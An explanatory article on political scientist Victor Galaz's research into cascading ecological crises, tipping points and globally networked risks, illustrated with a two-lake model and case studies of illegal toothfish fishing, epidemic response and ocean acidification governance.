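# Victor Galaz on Cascading, Globally Networked Risks and Tipping Points

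## Galaz's field and its basic concepts

Victor Galaz is a political scientist who studies how institutions cope with rapid environmental change. He is an associate professor at Stockholm University's Stockholm Resilience Centre and directs a programme on governance, technology and complexity at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' Beijer Institute of Ecological Economics. Princeton University's *Book Talk* (2025), an announcement of one of his lectures, gives his subject as "the political and governance challenges created by rapid global change". Many environmental treaties and agencies work on the assumption that nature changes slowly enough for people to measure the change, negotiate and adjust the rules. Since the late 2000s, Galaz has asked whether such institutions can handle abrupt change that crosses borders.

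The question grew out of an older one, which the ecologist Carl Folke and colleagues had called the problem of fit. They asked whether the rights, norms, rules and decision-making procedures that govern an ecosystem match the way it behaves. In 2008 Galaz and four co-authors, including Folke, updated the argument in a book chapter. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *The problem of fit between governance systems and environmental regimes* (2009), they looked in particular at whether institutions can reorganise after unforeseen impacts. *Institutional and political leadership dimensions of cascading ecological crises* (2011), which Galaz co-wrote, concentrated on surprises, when a system behaves in a qualitatively different way from what people expected. Its subject is the cascading ecological crisis, an abrupt ecological change that turns into a social crisis and moves across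 systems and spatial scales.

Cooperation is harder across borders because a state can compel it only within its own territory, and each government is tempted to let others carry the burden. Walker, Barrett and colleagues, including Galaz, concluded in *Looming global-scale failures and missing institutions* (2009) that transnational institutions had so far provided partial solutions at best.

### A lake and the people around it

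When the water in a shallow farmland lake is clear, light reaches the bottom and rooted plants can grow there. The plants help keep the water clear by holding the mud in place and taking up nutrients that algae would otherwise use. An ecologist could describe this without mentioning people, but much of the nutrient load comes from fertiliser, and how much farmers spread depends on crop prices, subsidies and the rules the local authority enforces. Anglers and bathers who like the clear water may press for stricter rules.

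Resilience researchers call all of this, including the people and rules, a social-ecological system. *The Problem of Fit between Ecosystems and Institutions* (Folke, Pritchard and colleagues, 2007) describes such systems as "not just linked but truly integrated". If the lake and the farmers shape each other in this way, an adviser who models the lake but treats the farmers as a fixed background will also get the lake wrong.

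Resilience is the capacity of a system to absorb a shock and keep working in much the same way. If a storm tears up part of the plant beds in a lake with few nutrients, the water clouds for a while, then the mud settles and the plants grow back. After farmers have spread a little more fertiliser every year for twenty years, the water may look as clear as before, but the algae have far more to feed on, and the same storm could finish off the plants. Resilience can therefore fall while the lake looks almost the same, and an agency that monitors only the clarity of the water would learn of the loss too late.

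Once the plants have gone, the lake changes quickly. Wind and bottom-feeding fish stir up the bare mud, the murky water shades out new seedlings, and algae take the nutrients. *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* uses a shallow lake's change from clear to turbid as an example of a regime shift, the large and lasting change of state that follows when an ecosystem passes a tipping point. Feedback then keeps the lake turbid, much as it used to keep it clear. Resilience in this sense isn't always desirable, since a ruined lake can be very resilient. According to *Toxic tides of change*, regime shifts usually result from several pressures that build on one another, including pollution, overexploitation, invasive species and swings in the climate. For the lake, that could mean a hot summer after twenty years of fertiliser.

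A cross-scale interaction is an influence that runs between levels. For example, a drought on another continent pushes up the world price of maize, so farmers around a lake plant more maize and fertilise it more heavily, and the runoff turns the lake murky. The levels can also be timescales. Phosphorus builds up in the mud over decades, an algal bloom forms in days, and the local council plans around its term of office.

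*Enhancing the Fit through Adaptive Comanagement* (Olsson, Folke and colleagues, 2007), which Galaz co-authored, examined how people try to match these scales in Kristianstads Vattenrike, a biosphere reserve in Sweden. It focused on bridging organisations, which connect groups working at different levels. Such organisations can themselves be vulnerable to disturbance, and the study identified what protects them: ways of combining several sources of knowledge, moral and political support in social networks, and legal and financial backing. This evidence comes from one reserve in a rich country with strong public institutions. Galaz's later work is largely about the harder question of whether anything can do the same job between states.

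### Two meanings of "tipping point"

The term "tipping point" comes partly from research on the changing ethnic make-up of American communities, and natural scientists adopted it later. It now has a strict sense and a loose one, and Galaz uses both.

In the strict sense, a tipping point is a level of change beyond which a system reorganises, often in a non-linear way, and does not return to its initial state even if the pressure on it eases. *The quiet crossing of ocean tipping points* (Heinze, Blenckner and colleagues, 2021) adopts this definition from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Feedback drives the reorganisation. In the lake, murky water kills plants, and the loss of plants makes the water murkier. The system often fails to return because of hysteresis, which means that its state depends on its history as well as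 on present conditions. Suppose the lake turns turbid when phosphorus reaches 100 micrograms per litre. Cutting the phosphorus back to 90 will not clear the water, because the plants that once held the mud in place are gone. The level may have to fall to 40 before they return. Between 40 and 100, the lake can be clear or turbid, depending on its past.

An abrupt change is not necessarily a tipping point under this definition. Heinze and colleagues point out that some abrupt changes are reversible, with the system having one state at each level of pressure. They also complain that environmental writers often misuse "tipping point" for any threshold past which damage increases. Their co-author Thorsten Blenckner works at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, so the disagreement exists within Galaz's own institute.

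In its loose sense, a tipping point is more or less any abrupt and damaging change. Galaz, Österblom and colleagues (2014) apply the term to ocean acidification, fisheries collapse and infectious disease outbreaks in *Global networks and global change-induced tipping points*. They keep it in quotation marks, and the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Consistent responses to unpredictable events* (2014) acknowledges that the concept is contested. *Operationalizing the Concept of Socio-environmental Tipping Points in River Basin Management* deliberately widens the term to cover any case, welcome or not, where a small change leads to a qualitatively different future for a complex system, and does not base its definition on feedback.

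Of Galaz's cases, fisheries come closest to meeting the strict test. The Resilience Alliance's *Global change and missing institutions* reprints an account of stocks so depleted that too few fish remain to rebuild them, even if all fishing stops. A disease outbreak has a real threshold, since it grows when each patient infects more than one other person. But most outbreaks end and leave the population roughly as it was, so they are not irreversible. Ocean acidification is harder to classify. Acidity rises gradually as seawater absorbs carbon dioxide, and at a certain point the minerals in many shells begin to dissolve. Heinze and colleagues treat it as a possible source of tipping points, but acknowledge that these are hard to detect because ecosystems respond in complicated ways and long records are lacking.

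The loose usage is defensible for a political scientist, because a health ministry or a fisheries agency has to react fast whether or not the change has hysteresis. The 2014 framework also deals expressly with "perceived" tipping points, meaning what the people responding believe is happening. But with the looser usage, findings about lakes do not automatically apply to other cases. The case for acting before a threshold is weaker when the damage can be undone. Thresholds are also easier to find in lakes than in the single global ocean, because there are many lakes to study. Marten Scheffer and colleagues, whose work the Resilience Alliance page reports, noted that researchers may discover where thresholds lie in systems whose transitions they can observe repeatedly.

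Galaz also draws on the idea of planetary boundaries, which The Solutions Journal's *Author Archives* describes as an attempt to define a "safe operating space" for humanity. Scientists have proposed nine: climate change, biosphere integrity, ozone depletion, ocean acidification, flows of nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus, land use, fresh water, airborne particles, and novel substances such as synthetic chemicals. Meng and Chen (2026) write in *The domino effect of climate tipping points* that humanity has already crossed several of these boundaries and that this raises the risk of passing climate tipping points. Boundaries are limits that scientists set, however, and need not coincide with tipping points.

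### Why connected systems fail together

A lake that turns turbid mainly hurts the people who live near it, but the damage from some risks can spread through worldwide connections, across borders and sectors. Galaz calls these "globally networked risks". The complexity scientist Dirk Helbing, of ETH Zurich, used the same phrase in the title of a 2013 article in *Nature*.

In *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, Helbing starts from the usual measure of risk, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage. This works tolerably when failures are independent. If each of ten power stations fails independently on one day in a hundred, all ten will fail together on one day in a hundred billion billion. But if the failure of one overloads the next, one failure may bring down all ten. Helbing calls the danger of such interdependent failures systemic risk. He uses the term "hyper-risks"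 when different kinds of network depend on one another, as energy, food, finance and climate do.

Helbing holds that connections can help as well as harm. In one of his simulations, 50 agents occupy a ring of 100 positions and play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating but each does better by exploiting a cooperator. The agents can move to positions with higher payoffs and copy successful neighbours. None cooperates at the start. As Helbing adds random links between positions, cooperation first spreads, then breaks down once the links pass a certain density.

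A second simulation models recovery from an infection that spreads over a grid of 2,500 points. Most points connect only to their four neighbours, but a few also have a long-distance link that represents air travel. Each healthy point earns one unit of money per step, and curing an infected point costs 80, so a fully healthy grid can pay for about 31 cures a step. In each step, an infected point has an 8 per cent chance of infecting any given neighbour and, while there is money, a 40 per cent chance of recovering. At those rates, it infects fewer than one of its four neighbours on average (0.08 × 4 ÷ 0.4 = 0.8), so a local outbreak tends to die out. When the money runs out, cures nearly stop and the infection spreads explosively. Helbing concludes that the time to stop a cascade is at the beginning, when it may not yet look threatening.

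These failures can happen even when no one does a bad job. In a dense enough crowd, unintended pushes pass from body to body and add up until people fall and others fall over them. Better behaviour does not prevent this, and some kinds of crowd control make it worse. Similarly, a bank that spreads its risks over many partners is safer on its own, but when all banks do so, the links between them can become dense enough to carry one bank's failure to the rest. Helbing quotes the British Academy's explanation of why nobody foresaw the financial crisis of 2007–08, which was that "Everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly on its own merit." Each bank managed its own exposure, but the system failed because of the pattern of exposures between banks, which no one was responsible for managing.

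The article supports some of its claims better than others. Its simulations show that a mechanism can work in a small artificial world, but they do not measure actual trade or finance, and Helbing acknowledges that a good overview of global interdependencies is lacking. His suggestion that the world's man-made systems may get out of control "sooner or later" goes well beyond what the simulations show. Galaz, Tallberg and colleagues (2017), in *Global Governance Dimensions of Globally Networked Risks*, would add that research of this type makes naive assumptions about how states and other actors behave.

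The sociologist Miguel Centeno and colleagues at Princeton reached a similar view from case studies. *The Emergence of Global Systemic Risk* (2015), their review, defines the global system as a set of tightly coupled interactions that keep information, capital, goods, services and people flowing. They examine trade, finance, infrastructure, climate change and public health, and argue that globalisation's unprecedented connectedness itself generates instability and fragility.

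*Global Systemic Risk* (2013), an earlier research proposal by Centeno's group at the Princeton Institute for International and Regional Studies, defines systemic risk as the threat that individual failures pose to a whole system through contagion. It attributes much of this risk to efficiency. Manufacturers save money by keeping almost no stock, buying from fewer suppliers and shipping through six narrow passages (Panama, Suez, Gibraltar, the Bosporus, Hormuz and Malacca). A factory with a month's supply of parts can keep running through a two-week closure of the Suez Canal, while one with two days' supply cannot. But holding more stock raises a factory's costs, and it may lose its customers long before any canal closes. Meanwhile, insurance, hedging and safeguards can make the system look sturdier even as its growing number of connections makes it more fragile, much as a lake full of phosphorus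 can still look clear.

"Systemic", like "tipping point", has a stricter and a looser use. The Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* (2016) uses the Icelandic eruption of 2010 to introduce Centeno's work. Ash from the eruption stopped flights over Europe for six days and hurt businesses from fashion houses to electronics companies. Slides from his group, Princeton University's *Global Systemic Risk* (2022), use a stricter definition. A systemic collapse must critically impair the system's core function, show hysteresis, and have its main cause inside the system, whatever triggered it. The ash cloud disruption does not qualify, because its main cause was a volcano, outside the system, and flights resumed, but the financial crisis is a much better candidate.

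Connections also protect people. A village that eats only what its own lake provides won't lose food when a canal closes, but it has no other source if the lake fails. The Princeton proposal acknowledges that few would argue for a return to self-sufficiency, and Helbing's remedies are selective: back-up systems that run on different principles, limits on size, sparser networks, and weak points that break early like a fuse. The remaining disagreement is over which connections to loosen and who has the authority to do it.

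### The main works in order

- 2008: the book chapter on the problem of fit asks whether institutions match the dynamics of the ecosystems they govern.
- 2009: Walker and colleagues describe global problems that outpace the institutions meant to deal with them.
- 2011: *Institutional and political leadership dimensions of cascading ecological crises* sets out what such crises demand of leaders and institutions.
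- 2014 (in print 2016): Galaz and colleagues compare how global networks respond to three perceived tipping points.
- 2017: Galaz and colleagues bring together what the social sciences know about governing globally networked risks.
- 2021: "Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability", which the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Victor Galaz* lists among his key publications, extends the analysis to AI.
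- 2025: the book *Dark Machines*, according to the Beijer Institute's *New book* (2025), examines how AI and digitalisation affect society and the living planet.

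## How an ecological shock spreads across scales and borders

Most emergencies come with either some warning or a clear chain of command, but a cascading ecological crisis may have neither. Forecasters can see a hurricane days ahead, so even a poor country has time to move people off the coast. An earthquake strikes without warning, but it does most of its damage in one region, where the rescue services know who is in charge. *Institutional and political leadership dimensions of cascading ecological crises*, which Galaz wrote with Fredrik Moberg, Eva-Karin Olsson, Eric Paglia and Charles Parker, acknowledges that such crises have parallels with other emergencies, but attributes the major differences to a combination of missing early warnings, abrupt ecological change, and decision-makers whose capabilities do not match a problem that moves between scales.

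Suppose a town gets its drinking water from a lake that years of fertiliser runoff have made turbid, and toxic algae force the waterworks to close. A cannery that depends on the water stops production, and its customers abroad run short. The farm agency could have limited the fertiliser, but it wasn't responsible for drinking water. The health authority must now handle the emergency without any power over farms, and neither body has any influence over the cannery's customers. Specialists already study each stage of this sequence, from the slow drivers to the institutional failure. But Galaz and his co-authors complained that neither crisis-management researchers nor scholars of institutions had sufficiently worked out the problems it poses for political leaders.

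### When one lake tips another

A small model shows how an abrupt change can pass from one system to the next. Ann Kristin Klose and colleagues use it in *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*, and it is the simplest standard description of a system with two alternative states:

dx/dt = x − x³ + c

For a lake, x is its condition (negative when clear, positive when turbid), c is the pressure on it, such as the inflow of nutrients, and dx/dt is how fast its condition changes. The quantities have no units. The lake is at rest when the right-hand side of the equation equals zero. With no pressure, it can rest at −1, clear, or at 1, turbid. As c rises, the clear resting point moves up, and it vanishes when c passes 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. The lake's condition has only reached about −0.577 by then, but the only resting point left is at about 1.155,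 so the lake turns turbid. It stays turbid until c falls below about −0.385.

Now suppose a stream runs from this lake to a lower one. Without the stream, the pressure on the lower lake is 0.2, about half of what would tip it. The stream adds 0.2 times the upper lake's condition, x₁, so the total pressure is 0.2 + 0.2x₁.

| Upper lake | x₁ | Total pressure on lower lake | Lower lake |
|---|---|---|---|
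| Under no pressure | −1 | 0 | Clear |
| Just before it tips | −0.577 | 0.085 | Clear |
| After it tips | 1.155 | 0.431 | Turbid |

The lower lake tips even though its own pressure never rises above 0.2. Klose and her colleagues conclude that the same could happen along a chain of lakes. They also conclude that the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which influence each other, might tip before either reaches the threshold it would have alone. Their result is qualitative and establishes that a cascade is mathematically possible, but the numbers above do not come from any real lake.

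The model also helps explain why warnings may be missing. Near a threshold, a system usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Ecologists call this critical slowing down and look for signs of it in monitoring data. In the model, the rate of recovery is 3x² − 1. As the upper lake approaches its threshold, this rate falls from 2 to 0, so someone monitoring it over time might notice. In the lower lake, the rate falls only from 2 to about 1.7 before the upper lake tips and causes the lower one to tip too. Someone monitoring only the lower lake would therefore see almost no warning.

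Abrupt changes are even harder to anticipate in real lakes, as *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) reports. Even in theory, not every kind of abrupt change should produce critical slowing down. Meng and Chen describe most existing methods for the climate as diagnostic, meaning that they can detect statistical dependencies between parts of the system but cannot predict precisely when a particular part will tip.

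Galaz has also looked for warnings outside the ecological data. In *Webcrawlers and ecological monitoring*, he and his colleagues explored whether software could search the internet for informal signs of ecological change and its drivers. Researchers had already used email lists in a similar way, to share sightings of coral bleaching around the world. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a much later review, likewise recommends that monitoring programmes track human pressures together with the state of the ecosystem. This is the right approach for the lower lake, because the useful warning was upstream.

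Halving either the strength of the link or the lower lake's own pressure would have saved the lower lake. When the upper lake tipped, the total pressure on the lower lake would have been 0.315 with the weaker link or 0.331 with the reduced local pressure, both below the threshold. Blocking the stream after both lakes have tipped is too late, because the pressure on the lower lake drops only to 0.2 and it stays turbid. Even fully restoring the upper lake only lowers the pressure to around zero, far above the −0.385 at which the lower lake would clear.

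### Links through feed, trade and rain

Trade, such as a shipment of soybeans, can connect distant ecosystems. *Anatomy and resilience of the global production ecosystem* (Nyström, Jouffray and colleagues, 2019), which Galaz co-wrote, treats the world's farms, plantations, fisheries and fish farms as a single system that is homogeneous, highly connected and short of internal feedback. A fishing village that empties its own bay soon goes hungry and has a reason to stop. Shoppers on another continent don't get that feedback because they can buy fish from somewhere else.

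The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *An altered planetary anatomy* (2019) gives some of the paper's figures. Pigs supply 40 per cent of the world's meat and chickens 34 per cent, and about 30 species supply more than 80 per cent of farmed fish and shellfish. People have already converted over 75 per cent of the land surface, and about 90 per cent of fish stocks are fully exploited or overexploited, so there is little unused land or sea to turn to when production fails. Fish farms increasingly feed their stock on crops, so a drought or crop pest can now cut the supply of seafood. After a bad harvest, buyers can still switch from bread to fish, but the fish supply is less independent of crops than it used to be.

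Nyström and colleagues argue that this arrangement produces high and predictable supplies in the short term and new, interacting risks in the longer term. Both claims are plausible, but the figures support the first better than the second. They document the concentration well but do not show how often a shock in one sector has reached another, or whether this happens more than it used to.

The authors want to use this concentration to bring about change by redirecting finance, making supply chains traceable, and working with "keystone actors", the few large corporations that dominate each sector. Researchers at the centre already work with ten of the largest seafood companies, which have some 600 subsidiaries in at least 90 countries. A promise from these companies can affect operations in many countries, but it also leaves a great deal depending on a small group.

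Shocks can also cross borders without trade. Indian farmers pump groundwater to irrigate their fields, part of it evaporates, and winds carry the moisture to East Africa. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Falling off the radar* (2019), this irrigation contributes up to 40 per cent of East Africa's rain in some months. Overuse could exhaust the wells. Conserving the groundwater could also cause a shock, as Patrick Keys of Colorado State University, who led the research, told Kelsey Simpkins in *What is Anthropocene Risk?*, an interview for the research network Future Earth. If India pumps less, farmers in East Africa who have adapted to the extra rain may lose it.

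Keys, Galaz and their co-authors call such dangers Anthropocene risks, after the proposed name for a geological epoch in which people dominate the planet's processes. These risks arise from human activity, interact with the worldwide connections between societies and ecosystems, and involve complex relationships across scales. They can develop at very different speeds. Another of the group's cases is sea-level rise in large coastal cities. Many of these cities are planning for one or two metres, but Keys expects the sea to settle more than six metres higher in the long run, even if the climate stabilises soon. Unlike the sudden crises Galaz described in 2011, this rise is slow, but it could make a later storm far worse.

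The concept also includes inequality, which is absent from the lake model. Keys told Simpkins that historical injustices such as colonialism and slavery still shape who gains from global trade and who bears its risks. He contrasted this with the World Economic Forum's regular survey of global risks, which asks a relatively elite group what worries them. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, Galaz objected that the Forum's work had failed to include the new realities of the Anthropocene and so favoured solutions that ignore them. The framework is meant to add what existing risk assessments tend to miss, and neither man wanted to abolish those assessments. A risk manager would still need some way to measure what the framework adds.

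### Institutions on the wrong scale

The lake model treats the strength of the link as a constant, but between societies it depends partly on what people do. A government that bans grain exports after a poor harvest passes the shortage on to its customers, while one that opens its reserves may stop the cascade at the border. People also act on rumours and forecasts, so prices can rise when traders merely expect a shortage. Mascareño (2022), in *Critical Transitions in Ecosystems and Society*, argues that the theory of critical transitions needs a proper account of communication, including the meanings people attach to events and the social structures they live in. He suggests that warning signs of a transition may appear in communication. A single number for a society's condition cannot represent any of this, or the fact that a crisis can ruin some people while others profit.

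Cumming (2022), in *A mechanistic framework for social–ecological mismatches*, notes that people cope well with direct causes and with changes that fit within a lifetime, such as seasons and plant growth, but much less well with changes that are slow, cover large areas or have indirect causes. The phosphorus in the mud is an example of slow change, and the Indian rain involves an indirect cause. Libraries, scientific records and oral traditions can extend a society's memory, but people have to consult them before the crisis.

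Once a large ecosystem begins to shift, it may change faster than its size suggests. *Regime shifts occur disproportionately faster in larger ecosystems* (2020) concludes that governments should prepare for ecosystems of up to about a million square kilometres to change within years or decades, rather than centuries. The long stability of a vast, little-disturbed ecosystem is a poor guide to how fast it could collapse. If an international body needs a decade to agree on rules, most of the change could therefore happen before the rules are in place.

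In 2009, Walker and colleagues applied this concern to global problems ranging from energy, food and water crises to climate disruption, declining fisheries, ocean acidification, emerging diseases and antibiotic resistance. They argued that these problems and their many interactions were outpacing the institutions meant to deal with them. Institutions can be missing even where treaties exist. For example, there may be one organisation for fisheries and another for the climate, but nobody responsible for what warming does to fish. They also warned that competition between countries can undermine even the partial solutions those countries have agreed on.

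### Are crises becoming more entangled?

By the early 2020s, many people had begun to call this situation a polycrisis, meaning crises in different global systems that are causally entangled and worsen one another. A run of unrelated disasters does not count. The term also describes harm that is already under way, whereas systemic risk refers to harm that might occur. Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word in the 1990s, and it became fashionable at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023. Critics replied that the world had seen overlapping crises before, and some thought the term hid the economic interests behind the crises.

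Researchers who study polycrises usually separate slow stresses from the sudden events that trigger a crisis. In 2008, the stresses included opaque securities and tight links between banks' balance sheets, and the trigger was the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Crises in different systems can then become entangled by several routes:

- A shared stress weakens several systems at once. Climate change, for example, can damage harvests and also push people and wild animals into closer contact, which makes new diseases more likely.
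- A shared trigger sets off several crises. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed disrupted both energy and food supplies.
- In a domino effect, one crisis causes or worsens another, as when the Covid-19 pandemic deepened economic inequality.
- In a feedback loop, crises keep worsening each other. A pandemic overwhelms hospitals, and overwhelmed hospitals make the pandemic worse.

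How the shock reaches the lower lake affects which policy will work. Blocking the stream protects the lake from a domino effect, but it doesn't help if the same fertiliser is ruining both lakes.

If crises are becoming more entangled, more of them should occur together. Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of the polycrisis*, tested this with records from 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. They sorted shocks into six categories: climatic, geophysical, ecological, economic, technological and conflict. They counted every pair of shock types that struck the same country in the same year. A country with a flood, a currency crisis and an epidemic in 1991 would contribute three pairs.

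Co-occurrence rose worldwide from 1970 to 2000. It rose fastest in Asia, reaching nearly 1.75 per cent of the theoretical maximum, while other regions peaked at between 0.5 and 1 per cent. The percentages are small because the maximum would require every country to suffer every type of shock in a single year. After 2000, co-occurrence fell in every region except the Middle East and Africa, where it levelled off. Delannoy and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge the common assumption that shocks have grown steadily more numerous and more concurrent. One of the co-authors, Magnus Nyström, is from Galaz's own circle and led the 2019 paper on the global production ecosystem.

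Even the rise in co-occurring shocks before 2000 is uncertain, because pairs multiply faster than shocks do: four types of shock in one year make six pairs, and eight types make 28. Better record-keeping alone can therefore produce a steep rise in co-occurrence. Much of the data comes from EM-DAT, an international disaster database whose coverage became more systematic over time, and the authors think this could also help explain why the trend stopped around 2000. Poorer countries report less, and a flood that crosses three borders may be counted three times. The food-production data end in 2013, and the study leaves out migration, social unrest and trade conflicts. It also leaves out severity, because the figures for deaths and costs were too inconsistent to use, so a minor flood counts as much as a catastrophic one.

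The authors also stress that two shocks in the same year are not necessarily cause and effect. After they excluded terrorist attacks, which dominate the records, one of the most frequent pairs was a flood and a currency crisis. Floods are so common that many of these pairs must be coincidences, though floods may sometimes weaken currencies.

For Galaz's argument, the study's biggest limitation is that it only looks for pairs of events within the same country. If a drought in Brazil raises the price of feed and bankrupts fish farms in Vietnam, the study doesn't count the two events as a pair. The data also stop just before the Covid-19 pandemic. The results count against the claim that shocks everywhere are accumulating faster and faster, but they don't show whether a shock in one country now spreads to others more easily, which is the main question in the work on cascades.

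### Connections that absorb shocks

Connections carry grain, aid, vaccines and warnings as well as shocks. A factory that exports can keep selling when its local customers stop buying, but it is also exposed to a recession in its export market or a glut elsewhere in the world. No general theory settles whether connection makes a country safer on balance, which depends on how often it helps or harms and by how much.

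The two lakes show how a single link can do both. While the upper lake is in perfect health, it sends down clean water, and the lower lake can bear a pressure of up to 0.585, compared with 0.385 without the connection. After the upper lake tips, that limit drops to about 0.154, even though the stream between them has not changed. Someone who studied the lakes only in good years would see only that the connection made the lower one safer. Much of the evidence that trade stabilises food supplies may have the same weakness if it comes from periods in which the main exporters did well.

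The arrangement of links also affects how a failure spreads. Engineers and ecologists often recommend modular systems, in which tightly connected groups have few links to one another, because a failure can then stay within one group. But *Regime shifts occur disproportionately faster in larger ecosystems* found that modularity may do little to slow a collapse once it has started, and that evenly connected systems shift relatively slowly. This complicates Nyström and colleagues' case against a homogeneous, highly connected world, which might tip more easily but collapse more slowly, giving people more time to respond.

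It is unclear how well anyone could use that time. Global Tipping Points' *Cascade governance* (2023) acknowledges that policymakers have limited ability to predict cascades, and that researchers know little about whether weakening or breaking key links would stop one in progress. It therefore prioritises keeping ecosystems and the climate away from their tipping points, and making societies resilient enough to withstand the effects if one tips anyway. For the lower lake, prevention would mean cutting its own fertiliser load while the water upstream is still clear.

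## How international networks respond to tipping points

No international body has general responsibility for abrupt ecological change. When a fish stock starts to fail or a new virus appears, the response often comes from a loose collection of government agencies, UN bodies, scientists, charities and companies cooperating across borders. Galaz, Henrik Österblom, Örjan Bodin and Beatrice Crona studied three such collections, which they call global networks, in "Global networks and global change-induced tipping points" (2014). They complained that scholars of institutions had made little progress analysing how such organisations try to anticipate, prevent or respond to tipping points at large scales. Galaz told the Stockholm Resilience Centre that people often judge the responses "too little, too late and managed by the wrong people".

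The three cases are ocean acidification, illegal fishing and epidemics. All are worldwide problems that are hard to govern, but they otherwise have little in common, so a feature that appears in all three networks is unlikely to be specific to one type of problem. For the two marine cases, members of the group could also draw on their own earlier research.

The comparison produced a framework that connects perceived tipping points, networks and formal institutions. People who believe a collapse is coming feel urgency and start to cooperate. Their network then helps existing institutions enforce their rules and also presses them to change. The institutions in turn shape the network, for instance by giving it money, a mandate or a secretariat.

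### Toothfish, epidemics and an acidifying ocean

The fishing case is the best documented. Patagonian toothfish live in the deep water around sub-Antarctic islands, and most of the catch goes to the United States, Japan and Europe. An intergovernmental body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), manages fishing there. Österblom and Bodin (2012) report in *Global Cooperation among Diverse Organizations to Reduce Illegal Fishing* that illegal boats took around 35,000 tonnes in 1997, four times the licensed quota and worth over $150 million. Their baited longlines also caught seabirds. That year, the commission's scientific committee warned that several albatross species were probably collapsing and that the toothfish might collapse too.

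Australia, France, Britain and New Zealand searched for illegal fishing boats with ships, aircraft and satellites, while licensed fishing companies and environmental groups supplied sightings and market information. CCAMLR's secretariat coordinates much of this work. It keeps a list of vessels that members agree have fished illegally, and being listed lowers a vessel's value. It also runs a catch documentation scheme, in which documents (originally paper, later electronic) accompany the fish from the boat to the market. Members use the list and the scheme to keep illegal catches out of their ports and shops, including catches from boats that patrols missed.

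After these measures began, illegal catches fell by about 90 per cent or more, while licensed catches stayed broadly stable. Österblom and Bodin think joint enforcement was the likely cause, rather than a shrinking market. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the estimates of illegal catches come from sightings and undocumented landings. These estimates would also fall if boats got better at hiding, and illegal operators did keep changing where and how they fished.

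Doctors, laboratories and health ministries are usually the first to notice an epidemic, though the first warning sometimes comes from a news report or an email list. The coordinator varies with the disease and the place, but the Stockholm Resilience Centre describes two bodies as central to any operation, the World Health Organization's (WHO) Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network and the emergency centre for animal diseases at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). WHO's network dates from April 2000 and had more than 300 partners by February 2024, according to *Inaugural meeting of Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network partners from Australia* (Dearing, Christopherson and colleagues, 2024). The main change was that institutions around the world gained a standing way to help a country in an emergency. It is hard to measure what that achieved, because nobody can count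 the epidemics it may have prevented.

Marine scientists detected ocean acidification through chemical measurements, and no single emergency brought organisations together to respond to it. The Global Partnership for Climate, Fisheries and Aquaculture (PaCFA) tried to get international organisations to address acidification, climate change and the loss of marine life together. Galaz, Crona and colleagues (2011), in *Polycentric systems and interacting planetary boundaries*, treat the partnership as an example of polycentric order, in which independent decision-making centres adjust to one another without a common authority above them. PaCFA's members shared information, coordinated some of their actions and settled conflicts. A few central people started most of the work, and the partnership later became more formal and turned into a task force within the UN's system for ocean affairs.

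The change in this case was mostly in the cooperation. The sea kept acidifying because the cause is carbon dioxide, and a fisheries partnership has no power over emissions. The cooperation may not have spread far either. In June 2026, Marine Technology News' *Global Governance Failing on Ocean Acidification and Food Security* described a study that found most international actors and agreements still treat acidification and food security separately, with FAO and the UN's climate convention as the main examples.

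### The four propositions

Galaz and his co-authors developed four working propositions about what a network must do to cope with such problems. The first concerns information processing and early warning. In all three cases, a few central organisations continuously gathered data and passed it on. Österblom and Bodin's survey of the toothfish network helps explain why. They identified 117 organisations, including 60 government bodies and 29 from the fishing industry, and asked each one which of the others it worked with to spot vessels, trace trade and develop policy. There are 6,786 possible pairs among 117 organisations, far too many for all of them to stay in touch with each other. If the rest report to one secretariat in an agreed format, 116 links are enough, but the network then depends heavily on the secretariat.

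This proposition fits the toothfish and epidemic cases well, though "early warning" means something different here than it did for the lake. These networks mostly collect information about ships and patients, which shows who is breaking the rules or falling ill but is only indirect evidence of how close a fish stock is to collapse. With acidification, better information could not make up for the lack of authority over its cause.

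The second proposition is that central organisations must be able to pool resources quickly from several levels and networks. A French patrol may sight a boat near the Kerguelen Islands that later lands its catch at a port on another ocean, where an inspector needs to know about the sighting. An influenza outbreak might first involve a local vet, then a national ministry and FAO, and then WHO once people catch it. PaCFA supports this proposition less, because it worked mainly among international organisations.

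According to the third proposition, networks also need a diverse response capacity, and all three networks expanded their membership with this in mind. CCAMLR pays for training workshops in regions where the capacity to respond is weak. The toothfish case is the clearest evidence that diversity matters. Some of the commission's member states had links to illegal boats through their flags, ports or citizens, which made the subject diplomatically awkward. Environmental groups, which did not have to worry about diplomacy, brought controversial reports to the commission, developed a forerunner of its official vessel list and lobbied for the catch documentation scheme. A network of governments alone might have taken much longer to do the same.

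The fourth proposition is that a network has to balance legitimacy and efficiency. Central organisations seem to gain legitimacy by admitting a larger and more varied membership and by making informal arrangements official, but this can slow the network down. PaCFA struggled with this balance as its policy recommendations became more explicit, because some members wanted tangible results while others feared exceeding the mandates their organisations had given them. Galaz and colleagues had already noted that internal tensions and unreliable outside funding made the partnership vulnerable. CCAMLR has a similar problem because it decides by consensus, which can delay effective measures.

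Balancing legitimacy and speed is a concern for anyone who runs a network, but the idea is hard to test. If a network slows down as it grows, that fits the idea, and if it stays fast, one can say that it found the right balance. To test the idea, researchers would have to define in advance how much delay a given gain in legitimacy should cause.

### Objections to the three cases

The authors call their analysis tentative, partly because it covers only three cases. They also developed the propositions with these cases in mind, so the cases can illustrate the propositions and show that they are plausible, but an independent test would need new cases.

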